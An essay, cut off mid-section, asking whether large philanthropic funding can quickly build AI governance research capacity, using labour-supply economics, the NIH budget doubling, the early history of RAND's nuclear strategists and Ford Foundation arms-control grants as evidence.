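# Can money rapidly build AI governance research capacity? The evidence from nuclear strategy, the NIH doubling and the field's own history

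## What it means to build research capacity, and why money may not buy it

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions, incentives and agreements that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Its questions are often narrow. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a research institute in London and Washington, lists several: what data governments need to understand AI's economic effects, which AI capabilities would make a biological attack more likely, and why American firms are putting data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

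Several AI companies test their systems for dangerous biological knowledge. Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher, built a simple model to estimate what the test results imply about actual attacks, using historical cases, expert judgements and base rates. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan its use. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject specialists and five expert forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, all with wide uncertainty. This kind of work requires some knowledge of biology and the history of terrorism, and a fair amount of forecasting skill, and few people have all three.

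How quickly the world could have more such people became a practical question in November 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, listed on the stock market. Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that its seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The pledge is not legally binding and names no recipients. Even if AI governance gets only a small part of that money, somebody has to find good uses for it. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, warned in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

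### Spending and capacity

Research capacity is the lasting stock of people, institutions and shared methods that can produce good research. A funder can double its yearly spending quickly, but capacity grows more slowly. It can even shrink while spending rises, for instance if an institute fills up with short-term staff writing commissioned reports and its senior people leave.

Funders who want research capacity pay for field-building, meaning fellowships, posts, centres and conferences intended to enlarge a field, rather than for individual research projects. How much capacity this adds depends on absorption, a field's ability to spend more money without lowering the quality of what that money buys.

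Research capacity requires trained people and also people able to supervise them, who get less attention and are probably scarcer. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025, while 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships, more than four fellows for every researcher. Even very good fellows need someone to tell them early on that a question is too big or has already been answered in another field, such as law.

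Institutions keep people employed between projects and let them build on one another's work. GovAI, for example, offered three of its former Research Scholars more permanent roles in 2025. Shared concepts save researchers from starting from scratch, and AI governance has borrowed heavily from other fields. In her review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, traces many of the borrowed concepts to nuclear strategy. One of them, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts mutual assured destruction to AI. It is the idea that a state would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the computers it depends on.

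Capacity also includes officials who can use the results, and GovAI describes expertise and staffing inside government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce". Demand for advice has grown. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share nearly tripled, to 37%, or about 38 witnesses. Academia's share fell to 15%, but that was still about fifteen people, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017.

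### When the money goes into pay

The economist Paul Romer (2001) explains in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* why a bigger budget may not produce more research. If people are the main input, spending on research (E) equals the number of researchers (N) times their average wage (w), so E = N × w. When N is fixed, doubling E only doubles w, so researchers earn more but do no extra research.

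It is hard to see from inside any one organisation when a grant has only moved a researcher between institutes. The institute with the grant does hire somebody, and the funder can meet the new recruit, but the recruit came from another institute in the field.

The number of researchers is rarely quite fixed. The effect of a larger budget depends on the supply elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by one per cent. If we assume for simplicity that ε is the same at every level of pay, then N is proportional to w^ε and E is proportional to w^(1+ε). When the budget doubles, pay grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1+ε)) and headcount by a factor of 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

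The table shows an imaginary field of 100 researchers who each cost $100,000, after its budget doubles from $10 million to $20 million. With an elasticity of 0.5, pay rises about 59% and headcount about 26%. With an elasticity of 2, pay rises about 26% and headcount about 59%.

| Supply elasticity | Pay per researcher | Researchers | Extra budget per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 100 | nobody added |
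| 0.5 | $159,000 | 126 | $385,000 |
| 1 | $141,000 | 141 | $241,000 |
| 2 | $126,000 | 159 | $170,000 |

The last column matters most to a funder. Even at an elasticity of 2, an added researcher costs 70% more than a researcher did before, because the people already in the field also get the higher pay.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) argued for a figure near the top of the table for American scientists and engineers in general. Salaries make up most spending on research and development (R&D), and the supply of R&D workers is "quite inelastic", so a significant part of any increase in federal money goes into higher wages. The usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Goolsbee also found that federal money raised wages at firms that received none of it, which made their own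 research more expensive. The same could happen to a small AI governance institute, or a government office, whose staff get offers from better-funded neighbours.

Elasticity depends on how long one waits, though. Van Reenen (2021), in *Innovation and human capital policy*, accepts that the supply of R&D workers could be inelastic in the short run but doubts that it is ever completely fixed, especially with immigration. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified all the significant postwar changes in R&D budgets at five US federal agencies and found that increases outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. These findings may be compatible with Goolsbee's, because Goolsbee's wage effects were largest for scientists tied to defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers, and wages can jump in the first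 years while new people are still in training.

None of these estimates concerns AI governance. The elasticity may be higher there because the field is tiny and can recruit from law, economics, political science and computing without noticeably draining any of them. But higher pay can attract only people who know that the jobs exist and what they pay. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering for information about their graduates' salaries. None supplied the distribution of salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools included salary information in the application packet.

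### Longer queues and weaker work

More money can also increase competition for grants. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that researchers submit more proposals when a funder offers more and larger grants. Some of those proposals usefully become research. But researchers also submit multiple proposals when the number of grants falls, so applications can increase whether funding grows or shrinks. An interviewee in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants* says that scientists responded to more money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biological research, with more buildings, students and doctorates than the money could support, and that the share of applications that won funding fell from 60% in the 1950s to 10% in 2025.

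Training makes the problem worse because it is easy to fund. A fellowship programme can start within months, while a lasting post commits an employer for years. A funder in a hurry will tend to pay for fellowships, and the field may then reach a career bottleneck, where it trains far more people than it has lasting posts for. GovAI's 74 fellows are not evidence that AI governance has reached one, since the institute also prepares people for work elsewhere. In 2025, alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute, among other places.

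A field can have both high pay and long queues of applicants. Many able graduates may apply for a junior post at modest pay, but no salary will produce a researcher with ten years' experience within two years. If the budget of such a field doubles, senior salaries rise and junior applicants still wait for posts. An average elasticity of labour supply for the whole field would hide both effects.

New money may also buy weaker research, because the strongest projects have often found funding already. Hurried hiring and thin supervision, part of what economists call adjustment costs, lower quality further. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that there was no sign of "a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research" in the years when the NIH's budget doubled. The NIH is a very large system, and a small field may have more good ideas left unfunded,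 but the doubling does show that a large increase in funding can come without an obvious jump in results.

A funder may also pay for relabelling, in which existing researchers describe their old work in a new field's words to win its money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. Even a small move to a neighbouring topic required substantial funding. Myers did not measure relabelling, but the temptation follows fairly directly, because describing old work in new terms is much easier than changing topics. A funder who cannot tell the two apart will mostly get relabelled work. However, Myers also found that the targeted grants seem to have attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

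### Why the record is hard to read

It is hard to tell from past attempts to build fields which of these failures is most common, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning how the same field would have developed without the money. If a subject grew after a foundation started funding it, the foundation may have caused the growth, or it may have backed a subject that was about to grow anyway.

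The best-known attempt to draw lessons for AI from such cases is Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser concluded that "obvious" methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, often work. He also stressed that fields differ greatly in whether they grew through deliberate effort or outside events, and thought that the early funders of bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, "got lucky" in how much their grants achieved.

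The finding that these efforts "often work" is encouraging up to a point, but it rests on cases that somebody thought worth writing up. Muehlhauser drew candidates largely from existing collections on the history of philanthropy, then favoured fields that resembled research on AI risk and had helpful sources. Historians seldom write about fields that took the money and went nowhere. He did look at two fields that struggled, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, where quarrels with scientists in neighbouring disciplines may have stunted growth.

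Economists have long known about this problem. Van Reenen recalls Zvi Griliches's 1958 study, which put the annual return on hybrid corn research at 700%. Griliches himself compared this to calculating the return on a successful oil well, when a fair figure would include the cost of all the dry holes. Fieldhouse and Mertens partly avoid the problem by studying many budget changes at several agencies over decades. AI governance has far fewer episodes to compare.

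So the evidence has to come from other fields, and each comparison is imperfect. The NIH offers the cleanest change in funding. Its budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stayed roughly flat in cash terms, so we can see the effects of both the boom and its end. But biomedical science already had laboratories, doctoral programmes and an established grant system. AI governance has much less of this. That may let it grow faster, since it can recruit from other professions, or it may leave the field with fewer people able to tell good work from bad.

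RAND, the American research institute that employed many of the early nuclear strategists, is closer in subject. At RAND, a handful of people from other disciplines had to think through a dangerous new technology with few precedents. Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw on the nuclear past for lessons about AI, and groups them under four problems: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of these headings covers who paid the strategists, how their employers found them or how long it took to train successors.

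Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against the objection that nuclear technology and AI differ too much. Researchers use the analogy to borrow concepts, to learn what to avoid and to make radical proposals thinkable, and none of these uses needs a close match. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, can serve as a warning even though software is very different from uranium. That defence seems right, but it does not apply to the growth of a research field. RAND's history can show how fast money produces AI governance researchers only if nuclear strategy and AI governance have similar funders, sources of recruits and competing employers, because these determine how fast a field grows.

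Nuclear strategy is only a loose match for AI governance on those points. Hatz notes that states controlled nuclear technology early on, while private industry dominates AI, and that nothing has produced agreement about AI's risks comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. RAND's first strategists worked mostly for one customer, the US Air Force. An AI governance institute studies products that private companies build, and it may lose its best people to them. The nuclear age is also a single case, a limit that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe acknowledge in their history of attempts to control the bomb.

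## 1946 to 1960: how RAND assembled the nuclear strategists

Project RAND was a plan to keep civilian scientists working for the US Army Air Forces after the Second World War. The air forces had come to depend on mathematicians, physicists and economists, and their commander, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, expected these people to return to universities and industry once the fighting stopped. Fred Kaplan's *Scientists At War*, in American Heritage, describes Arnold's solution. Arnold had $30 million left over from his wartime research budget. Over lunch on 1 October 1945, he promised $10 million of it (something like $180 million in today's prices) to the Douglas Aircraft Company, which would house an independent group of civilians studying intercontinental warfare. The money was enough to keep the group going for a few years without anyone pressing it for early results.

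Arnold had considered other homes for the group. A university could not easily handle secret material, and the civil service paid too little. A company might have conflicts of interest, but Arnold and Donald Douglas, the firm's president, were old hunting friends, and Arnold's son had married Douglas's daughter. Few funders today would be able or willing to choose a host because of personal ties like these.

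Accounts differ slightly on the starting date. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the contract to December 1945, while the historian David Hounshell (1997) writes in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* that the project was running as a separate division of Douglas by March 1946. The staff grew quickly by either account. John Williams, who led the mathematics division, became the fifth employee in 1946. By the autumn of 1947 RAND had a staff of 150, and Hounshell counts more than 200 professionals within two years of the start. Neither he nor Kaplan gives yearly totals after that.

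Douglas's managers came to think that housing the Air Force's advisers was hurting their chances of selling it aircraft, because any sale would raise suspicions of a conflict of interest. RAND's researchers disliked working inside a firm devoted to products. In February 1948 the Air Force's chief of staff agreed that RAND could leave. It became an independent non-profit corporation on 14 May, and the Air Force transferred its contract to the new corporation on 1 November.

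As a new non-profit, RAND had little to borrow against, and the Ford Foundation helped by giving it an interest-free loan and guaranteeing a bank loan. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, the two loans together supplied $1 million in operating capital, but its *RAND Corporation* puts the Ford loan alone at $1 million. Ford expanded its loan in 1952 so that RAND could branch out. RAND and the foundation were close, and SourceWatch's *RAND Corporation* notes that one man was for a time both chairman of RAND and president of the foundation.

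Even on the higher figure, Ford's first contribution was small next to Arnold's $10 million. It allowed RAND to leave Douglas and put up its own building in Santa Monica, which Hounshell thinks gave the organisation an air of permanence. But the Air Force was already paying RAND's running costs. A foundation creating a similar institute for AI without such a customer would have to cover the running costs as well.

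### Few of the staff worked on strategy

Most of RAND's 200 professionals were not strategists. By Hounshell's figures for the first half of 1949, the three engineering departments (missiles, electronics and aircraft) took 62% of the research budget, mathematics and nuclear physics 21%, social science 11% and economics 6%. If staff were divided in the same proportions, economics and social science had about 34 people between them. This estimate is rough, since the electronics department spent most of its budget on outside firms.

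Many of those 34 were not working on nuclear war either. Some estimated Soviet economic output. Nathan Leites, a political scientist, read Lenin and Stalin closely to work out the rules by which Soviet leaders made decisions. Probably a couple of dozen people at most wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1950s, including a few physicists and mathematicians.

Arnold had not planned for RAND to include social scientists. In early 1947 Olaf Helmer, a logician in the mathematics division, suggested that military problems also involved economics and politics. Williams took up the idea, partly because he was fond of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses. Applying it to the United States and the Soviet Union required knowing what each government valued, which the mathematicians did not know. Frank Collbohm, the Douglas engineer who directed RAND,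 at first saw little use for social scientists, but Williams persuaded him and then got approval from General Curtis LeMay, RAND's immediate superior in the Air Force. That September Williams held a six-day conference in New York to interest social scientists in the work.

This is Kaplan's version. Hounshell found no direct evidence that Williams played the decisive part, and thinks RAND employed some social scientists from the outset. In both versions, the staff used money meant for planning weapons to bring in people who would ask what the weapons were for. They could do so because nobody had tied the $10 million to a list of projects.

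Dividing $10 million by the number of strategists would give a misleading cost per strategist, because the strategists relied on RAND's engineers. James Digby, who worked at RAND for 40 years, attributes the influence of its advice largely to the technical studies behind it, on matters such as engine upgrades, radio propagation and strengthening air bases against attack. His account appears in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a collection of essays for the project's fiftieth anniversary.

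### Why RAND could hire so quickly

Many of the recruits had already trained during the war in operations research, a field that began in Britain and used the records of past operations to find better tactics. In 1941, for example, British aircraft set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a submarine had on average two minutes' warning and could dive that far. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues noticed that pilots could no longer locate a submarine at 100 feet, but that one caught by surprise at about 25 feet was still within reach. They recommended setting the charges to explode at 25 feet. The results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

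By the end of the war every unit of the US Army Air Forces had analysts of this kind. Bunk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes how civilian scientists went against official doctrine by proposing to strip the armour from B-29 bombers. The lighter aircraft flew faster and more of them came back. Collbohm and two other RAND founders had worked on the B-29 campaigns. Williams, Helmer and Edwin Paxson, who led RAND's first large study, had all belonged to the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel.

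The supply of suitable researchers was probably very elastic in 1946. They had worked on military problems before, and the end of the war had made them all available at once, an advantage few fields get. RAND also needed only a small share of them, so it could hire without bidding up everyone's pay.

The wartime pool explains the mathematicians better than it explains the strategists. Bernard Brodie was a political scientist from Yale. Andrew Marshall, who joined in 1949 and spent more than six decades in defence analysis, had worked in a factory during the war and then studied at the University of Chicago (Schutte 2015, *Casting Net Assessment*). Charles Hitch, head of the economics department, fits better because he had assessed bomb damage for a wartime intelligence unit. Nobody had trained in nuclear strategy because the subject did not exist. Digby remembers that most of the staff knew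 little even about ordinary air strategy. Paxson had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and Helmer organised games of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces.

The freedom RAND offered attracted such people. Under its founding principles, RAND was to choose its own subjects as far as possible, and its staff liked to call it a university without students. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* suggests that this freedom attracts some first-rate minds more than money or position does. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave up a tenured post at Stanford for RAND in 1952.

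Bellman had first spent a couple of summers at RAND, a common route to a job there. Kenneth Arrow, then an economist looking for a dissertation topic, spent the summer of 1948 at RAND. Helmer asked him how game theory could apply to countries, since the theory needs a utility function, a numerical measure of how much a player values each outcome, and it was unclear how a whole country could have one. By July 1949 Arrow had written *Social choice and individual values*, which earned him his doctorate and was later singled out by the Nobel committee. Summer visits let RAND and the visitor judge each other with little commitment, and let RAND work with academics it could not have hired outright.

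The pay was good too. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who became a permanent employee in 1959, recalled that his starting salary matched the most his father had ever earned, though he also said he would have worked there for nothing. Several former colleagues describe their terms of employment in *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), a compilation of staff memories. When the engineer Ed Barlow caught polio in 1952, RAND kept him on full salary for months and sent a safe to his house so that he could work on secret papers there. These are fond recollections by people who stayed, and people who left unhappy would be unlikely to write for an alumni bulletin.

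Secrecy delayed some of RAND's hiring. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear data, gave RAND staff no clearances until LeMay applied pressure in July 1947, and RAND's physics division began in 1948 with three people. In 1955 RAND was still renting rooms elsewhere in Santa Monica, partly for recruits awaiting clearance.

RAND also had a client that could act on its findings. In 1946 LeMay wanted a satellite feasibility study within three weeks because the Navy was preparing its own. RAND delivered it two days before the Navy's report came in. RAND's missile studies of 1953 and 1954 helped persuade the Air Force to begin its ballistic missile programme in 1955. Few employers could have offered researchers as much influence, and a philanthropist cannot easily supply it.

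Collbohm turned down some chances to expand RAND. Senior officials impressed by RAND's missile work asked whether it would take charge of engineering the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). He refused because he thought the job would change RAND unacceptably, although some of his staff disagreed. When a laboratory that simulated air defence grew into a large and routine training operation, RAND spun it off as a separate company. RAND may have absorbed money well partly because its director was willing to limit its growth.

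### Two disappointing studies and the basing study

Hounshell, drawing on David Jardini's dissertation about RAND, calls the organisation's first big strategic study a debacle. Paxson wanted to find the best way to bomb the Soviet Union by comparing whole combinations of aircraft, weapons, tactics and costs instead of single tactics, a method he called systems analysis. His team compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs, looking for the most damage per dollar in a single strike. The calculation favoured a huge fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type, but the team had ignored how little nuclear material the United States had for the bombs. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted better aircraft, hated the result.

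Ed Barlow's study of how to defend the United States from air attack followed, and ended in 1951. Hounshell judges that it too failed to produce a workable general method. Digby is kinder, pointing out that the teams sketched several weapons that the armed services later built, including the Hawk air defence missile. Both judgments can be right, and either way RAND gave up looking for a general theory of air war and turned to narrower problems.

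By 1951 RAND had been running for five years, and a funder reviewing its work on strategy would have found two large disappointments. On a short grant, RAND might not have got a third attempt.

The basing study began that same year, when the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new bases. American jet bombers had a short range, so the Air Force kept many of them overseas, close to their targets. Its officers expected a plan that would make the bomber force as effective as possible, and they assumed they would have enough warning to launch before Soviet bombs fell. In effect, they were planning for an American first strike.

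Albert Wohlstetter and his team studied how many American bombers would survive a Soviet first strike. They visited the Strategic Air Command's bomber bases to learn in detail how the bases operated, and brought in experts on protecting aircraft. Bases near the Soviet Union would have little or no warning of an attack, so the Air Force could not count on launching its bombers. The team recommended keeping the bombers farther back or in the United States, relying more on long-range aircraft and refuelling in the air, and strengthening critical facilities. The aim was a second-strike force, one able to absorb an attack and still retaliate.

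Many officers disliked this answer and how hard Wohlstetter's team pressed it. The Air Force resisted at first but later accepted it, and when it deployed its Atlas missiles around 1960, Harry Rowen used the same reasoning to argue for underground silos. Much of this account comes from RAND's anniversary volume, which is likely to show some pride in RAND's work. But Hounshell, who has no such stake, also thinks the basing study probably influenced Air Force policy more than any other systems study before 1962. He adds that historians have paid it so much attention that they have distorted the picture of RAND as a whole.

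The team had answered a different question from the one the Air Force asked. Under an ordinary commission, it would have delivered the requested list of bases, and the list would have been little use after a surprise attack.

### The delay between the money and the ideas

The first important book on nuclear strategy was produced without RAND's help. In 1946 Brodie, then at Yale, edited *The Absolute Weapon*, in which he argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. He saw that this required the ability to retaliate. The book put the central idea of deterrence in print by the time RAND had five employees.

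The table dates some of the main works from 1946, when RAND began operating.

| Work | Date | Where the main authors worked | Years after 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodie (editor), *The Absolute Weapon* | 1946 | Yale | 0 |
| Briefing on the hydrogen bomb, by Plesset, Hitch and Brodie | 1952 | RAND | 6 |
| Full report of the basing study | 1954 | RAND | 8 |
| Wohlstetter, "The Delicate Balance of Terror" | 1959 | RAND | 13 |
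| Brodie, *Strategy in the Missile Age* | 1959 | RAND | 13 |
| Schelling, *The Strategy of Conflict* | 1960 | Harvard, after a year at RAND | 14 |
| Kahn, *On Thermonuclear War* | 1960 | RAND | 14 |
| Hitch and McKean, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* | 1960 | RAND | 14 |

The right-hand column overstates how long the thinking took. Brodie had only just joined RAND at the end of 1951, and the basing study took about three years once it started. Secrecy also delayed publication. The Air Force had the basing study's findings by 1954, but Wohlstetter's article did not appear until 1959. Bellman, by contrast, published most of his mathematical papers openly without delay. For much of the 1950s, people without clearances could see little of RAND's work on strategy, so it could not help them train or build on one another's arguments.

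RAND produced the hydrogen bomb briefing much more quickly than the books. In 1951 Ernst Plesset, who ran RAND's physics division, learned from friends at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that the bomb would probably work. He proposed a secret study of its implications, and he, Hitch, Brodie and the missile engineer James Lipp began in December. They drew circles showing how far blast and heat would reach, then laid them over maps. They estimated that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Lipp calculated that using the weapon on European battlefields would kill nearly two million people at best, and he left the project after three weeks.

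Brodie concluded that any exchange of such weapons would be national suicide, and that bombing targets inside the Soviet Union no longer served a rational purpose. Four people had produced the analysis in about three months. In March 1952 Plesset briefed the secretaries of defence and state on it, and later that month Larry Henderson, RAND's vice-president in Washington, briefed President Truman.

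However, most listeners passed over Brodie's main point and were more interested in his suggestion that the bomb might stop the Soviet army on the battlefield. The briefings helped build support for making it. In a dissertation on RAND's influence, András Szalai argues that audiences accept an idea more readily when it fits what they already believe, and the reception of these briefings fits that account well. Access to a powerful client gave RAND influence, but the client decided which parts of its advice to follow.

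### Did the field come from one institution?

Judged by the people and methods that lasted, the Air Force's money seems at first sight to have bought a great deal of research capacity at RAND. RAND employed Brodie, Wohlstetter, Kahn, Hitch, Marshall, Rowen and Ellsberg, and Hounshell calls it unquestionably the leading centre for game theory between 1946 and 1962. Robert McNamara had read Hitch and McKean's book closely by the time he became secretary of defence in 1961, and he appointed Hitch, Rowen and other RAND analysts to senior posts. RAND people also took their specialist knowledge of Soviet politics to universities. Herbert Dinerstein went to Johns Hopkins, Myron Rush to Cornell and Leites to Chicago.

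But many of the ideas came from outside RAND. Brodie had published the core of deterrence theory at Yale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had laid the foundations of game theory in a 1944 book, before RAND existed. Thomas Schelling, perhaps the most original of the strategists, spent most of his career at universities. In 1951 a study at the California Institute of Technology, whose participants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, reached much the same view as Brodie on keeping nuclear weapons to the battlefield. Brodie and Oppenheimer had talked at least three times that February, mostly about nuclear targeting, and Kaplan could not tell whether either had influenced the other. Henry Kissinger wrote *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) for the Council on Foreign Relations in New York.

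RAND seems to have concentrated a field that had started in several places. It paid people to work on the subject full-time and gave them access to secret data, engineers and generals. A few universities had some of the ideas but none of those advantages. The historical record probably exaggerates RAND's contribution, since RAND kept good archives and its alumni were keen to be remembered. The wider field was less independent of the Air Force than a list of institutions suggests, because the Air Force also paid for Harvard's Russian Research Center, where RAND found many of its experts on the Soviet economy.

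### What went wrong, and whether the money caused it

RAND trusted its models too much, especially early on. Operations research had worked against submarines because analysts had hundreds of real attacks to study, but nobody had records of a nuclear war between two armed powers. Paxson's team could calculate the damage per dollar of any bomber fleet, but the calculation could not show whether damage per dollar was the right thing to maximise. Game theory had related problems, and Hitch said it had been "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. It handled a single contest between two players with exactly opposed interests, but RAND's mathematicians could not extend it to several players who learned, shared some interests and sometimes acted irrationally.

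Kaplan argues that the calculations began as a desperate attempt to think about an appalling weapon but hardened into a dogma that made nuclear war look like chess. He writes that leaders facing real crises shrank from applying the theories because the uncertainties were too great.

RAND's confidence in optimisation more likely came from its recruiting than from the Air Force, which did not ask for it and whose pilots were among the first to object. RAND could grow so fast because it hired from wartime operations research, and those recruits brought that confidence with them. Any field that expands quickly by hiring from one neighbouring discipline risks taking on its assumptions in the same way. But RAND's loose contract also funded critics of this approach. Hitch taught his economists to tackle smaller problems, and in the late 1950s a group under the economist Burton Klein used case studies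 to argue that nobody could plan the development of new weapons in detail, which contradicted one of the premises of systems analysis.

The "missile gap" did more damage in public. In the late 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, enough to destroy the American bombers on the ground. Several RAND analysts contributed to the Gaither committee, whose 1957 report to the president lent official support to this fear. RAND's work, and some of its staff, then helped to shape John F. Kennedy's campaign, which made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. Ellsberg later wrote that, according to the secret estimate of 1961, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs and the United States about forty, and that this overturned nearly all the classified studies he had read or worked on.

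Funding may have played some part here. RAND's analysts depended on official intelligence for the number of Soviet missiles, and the Air Force, which stood to gain new missiles from a high estimate, was one of the bodies supplying it. Yet the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which was not RAND's main client, made the same mistake. An independent institute funded by foundations would have had no secret data with which to correct anyone. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) instead attributes the error to American analysts' assumption that Soviet leaders reasoned as they did. A strategist who would have rushed to build missiles in Moscow's place could easily believe that Moscow was doing so. More diverse funding would not obviously have corrected this assumption, though more people who knew the Soviet Union well might have helped.

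The Vietnam War tested RAND's independence after its period of greatest growth, with mixed results. In 1962 two consultants reported that a South Vietnamese programme to move villagers into defended settlements was going worse than officials believed. The government sponsor wanted to attach a two-page rebuttal to every copy of the report. RAND threatened to stop working for the sponsor, and the sponsor backed down.

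Two years later Collbohm told Guy Pauker, a political scientist who specialised in Southeast Asia, that RAND was not doing its share of work on Vietnam. Pauker thought American involvement would be a big mistake and wanted to keep RAND out, but Collbohm overruled him. They went to Washington, where officials had drawn up some 25 topics, and chose one from McNamara, on who the Vietcong were and what motivated them. Rowen, by then at the Pentagon, agreed to fund the project at once. By December 1964 the team had analysed more than 300 interviews and found that the Vietcong were highly dedicated and would be very hard to defeat. McNamara's staff never passed the team's briefing on to him.

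In early 1965 Collbohm put Leon Goure in charge of the interviews. Goure used them mainly to study bombing, and reported that it was devastating the enemy's morale. McNamara asked to hear from him after every trip. According to Digby, Collbohm chose Goure partly to counter claims from Pauker's project that air power was ineffective. These are the memories of two participants, and Pauker had reason to resent what happened. Still, RAND, which got most of its money from the Air Force, had moved from an unwelcome finding about the enemy to a welcome one about bombing. Nobody in the Air Force seems to have ordered the change, and the Pentagon, not the Air Force, paid for the original project. But Collbohm had seen the Air Force as RAND's one true client for twenty years, and may have made the change without being told to.

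RAND's dependence on a single client is the failure most clearly caused by its funding. Collbohm believed that RAND should serve only the Air Force and should not discuss its findings outside Air Force circles. When Barlow asked in 1960 to work on something more constructive than Air Force problems, Collbohm told him he could, but that there would be no money to pay him.

The Air Force did try to use its position as RAND's funder. In the late 1950s its staff delayed the release of a study on limited nuclear war because the results contradicted official thinking. In 1962, when Congress was pressing the services to spend less on consultants, Air Force secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein in RAND. Collbohm replied that he would rather close it. Zuckert's deputy gave way, complaining that he had negotiated "with a gun at our head". Collbohm could make that threat because the Air Force had come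 to rely on RAND's advice. A young institute, or one whose work the funder could easily do without, would have had much less bargaining power.

Some of the pressure on researchers came from inside RAND. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, recalls that people with radical ideas often had to get past sceptical colleagues and nervous managers before they could argue with the Air Force. Collbohm privately disliked Herman Kahn's work on civil defence, meaning shelters and other protection for the population. During the war Collbohm had disguised Douglas's factories by having their roofs painted to look like city streets, and his fellow engineers had apparently laughed at him for it. Kahn felt stifled and left to found the Hudson Institute. The Air Force's generous contract made RAND free as an organisation, but it also gave Collbohm, who ran it, a lot of power over what that freedom meant for its researchers.

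RAND's bond with the Air Force broke in the 1960s. McNamara's office used RAND's methods to challenge the Air Force's plans and paid for RAND studies that the Air Force disliked. The Air Force responded by building up its own staff of analysts. Chalmers Johnson writes in *A Litany of Horrors*, a critical account, that the quarrel forced Collbohm out in 1966, but RAND's own record lists him as president until 1967. RAND moved into domestic social policy from 1966. It is still a large institute, but it has far less influence on American strategy than it had in the 1950s. Scholars who wanted to argue publicly for limits on nuclear weapons had never had much to offer the Air Force, and from 1958 they began to get money from foundations.

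## 1958 to 2023: foundations pay for arms control research, then leave

An early Ford Foundation grant helped to found the Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Powerbase's wiki page *International Institute for Strategic Studies* traces the grant to an Italian spa town in October 1957, where Denis Healey, a Labour politician who later became Britain's defence secretary, approached Ford's Shepard Stone. Healey wanted £1,000 to go on sending American articles to his associates. Stone replied that Ford gave nothing under $100,000, so Healey wrote a larger application and received $150,000, more than fifty times what he had first asked for. The story may be embellished, but if it is roughly right, Ford's minimum grant size is why a plan to mail articles became an institute. The institute opened in 1958 and still exists. It later found other donors, including the Mellon Foundation, which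 in March 1985 gave it $450,000 for research over ten years.

In the early 1960s Ford also paid for a Harvard and Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study group on arms control, meaning agreements and other measures that limit weapons or make their use less likely. Michael Krepon writes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that academics worked out most of the theory of arms control at the start of the Kennedy administration. So the main ideas came before the large foundation programmes, which mostly paid to keep the field staffed.

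### Ford's university centres

By the early 1970s, Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, were worried that they could not see who would replace the leading arms control experts, who belonged to the generation of the Second World War. Bundy had been Kennedy's national security adviser, and Doty had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament. According to local lore, they sketched their plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado. Steven Miller, who has long worked at the Harvard centre that Doty went on to lead, thinks the story might even be true. He pieced together the centre's history from documents and reminiscences.

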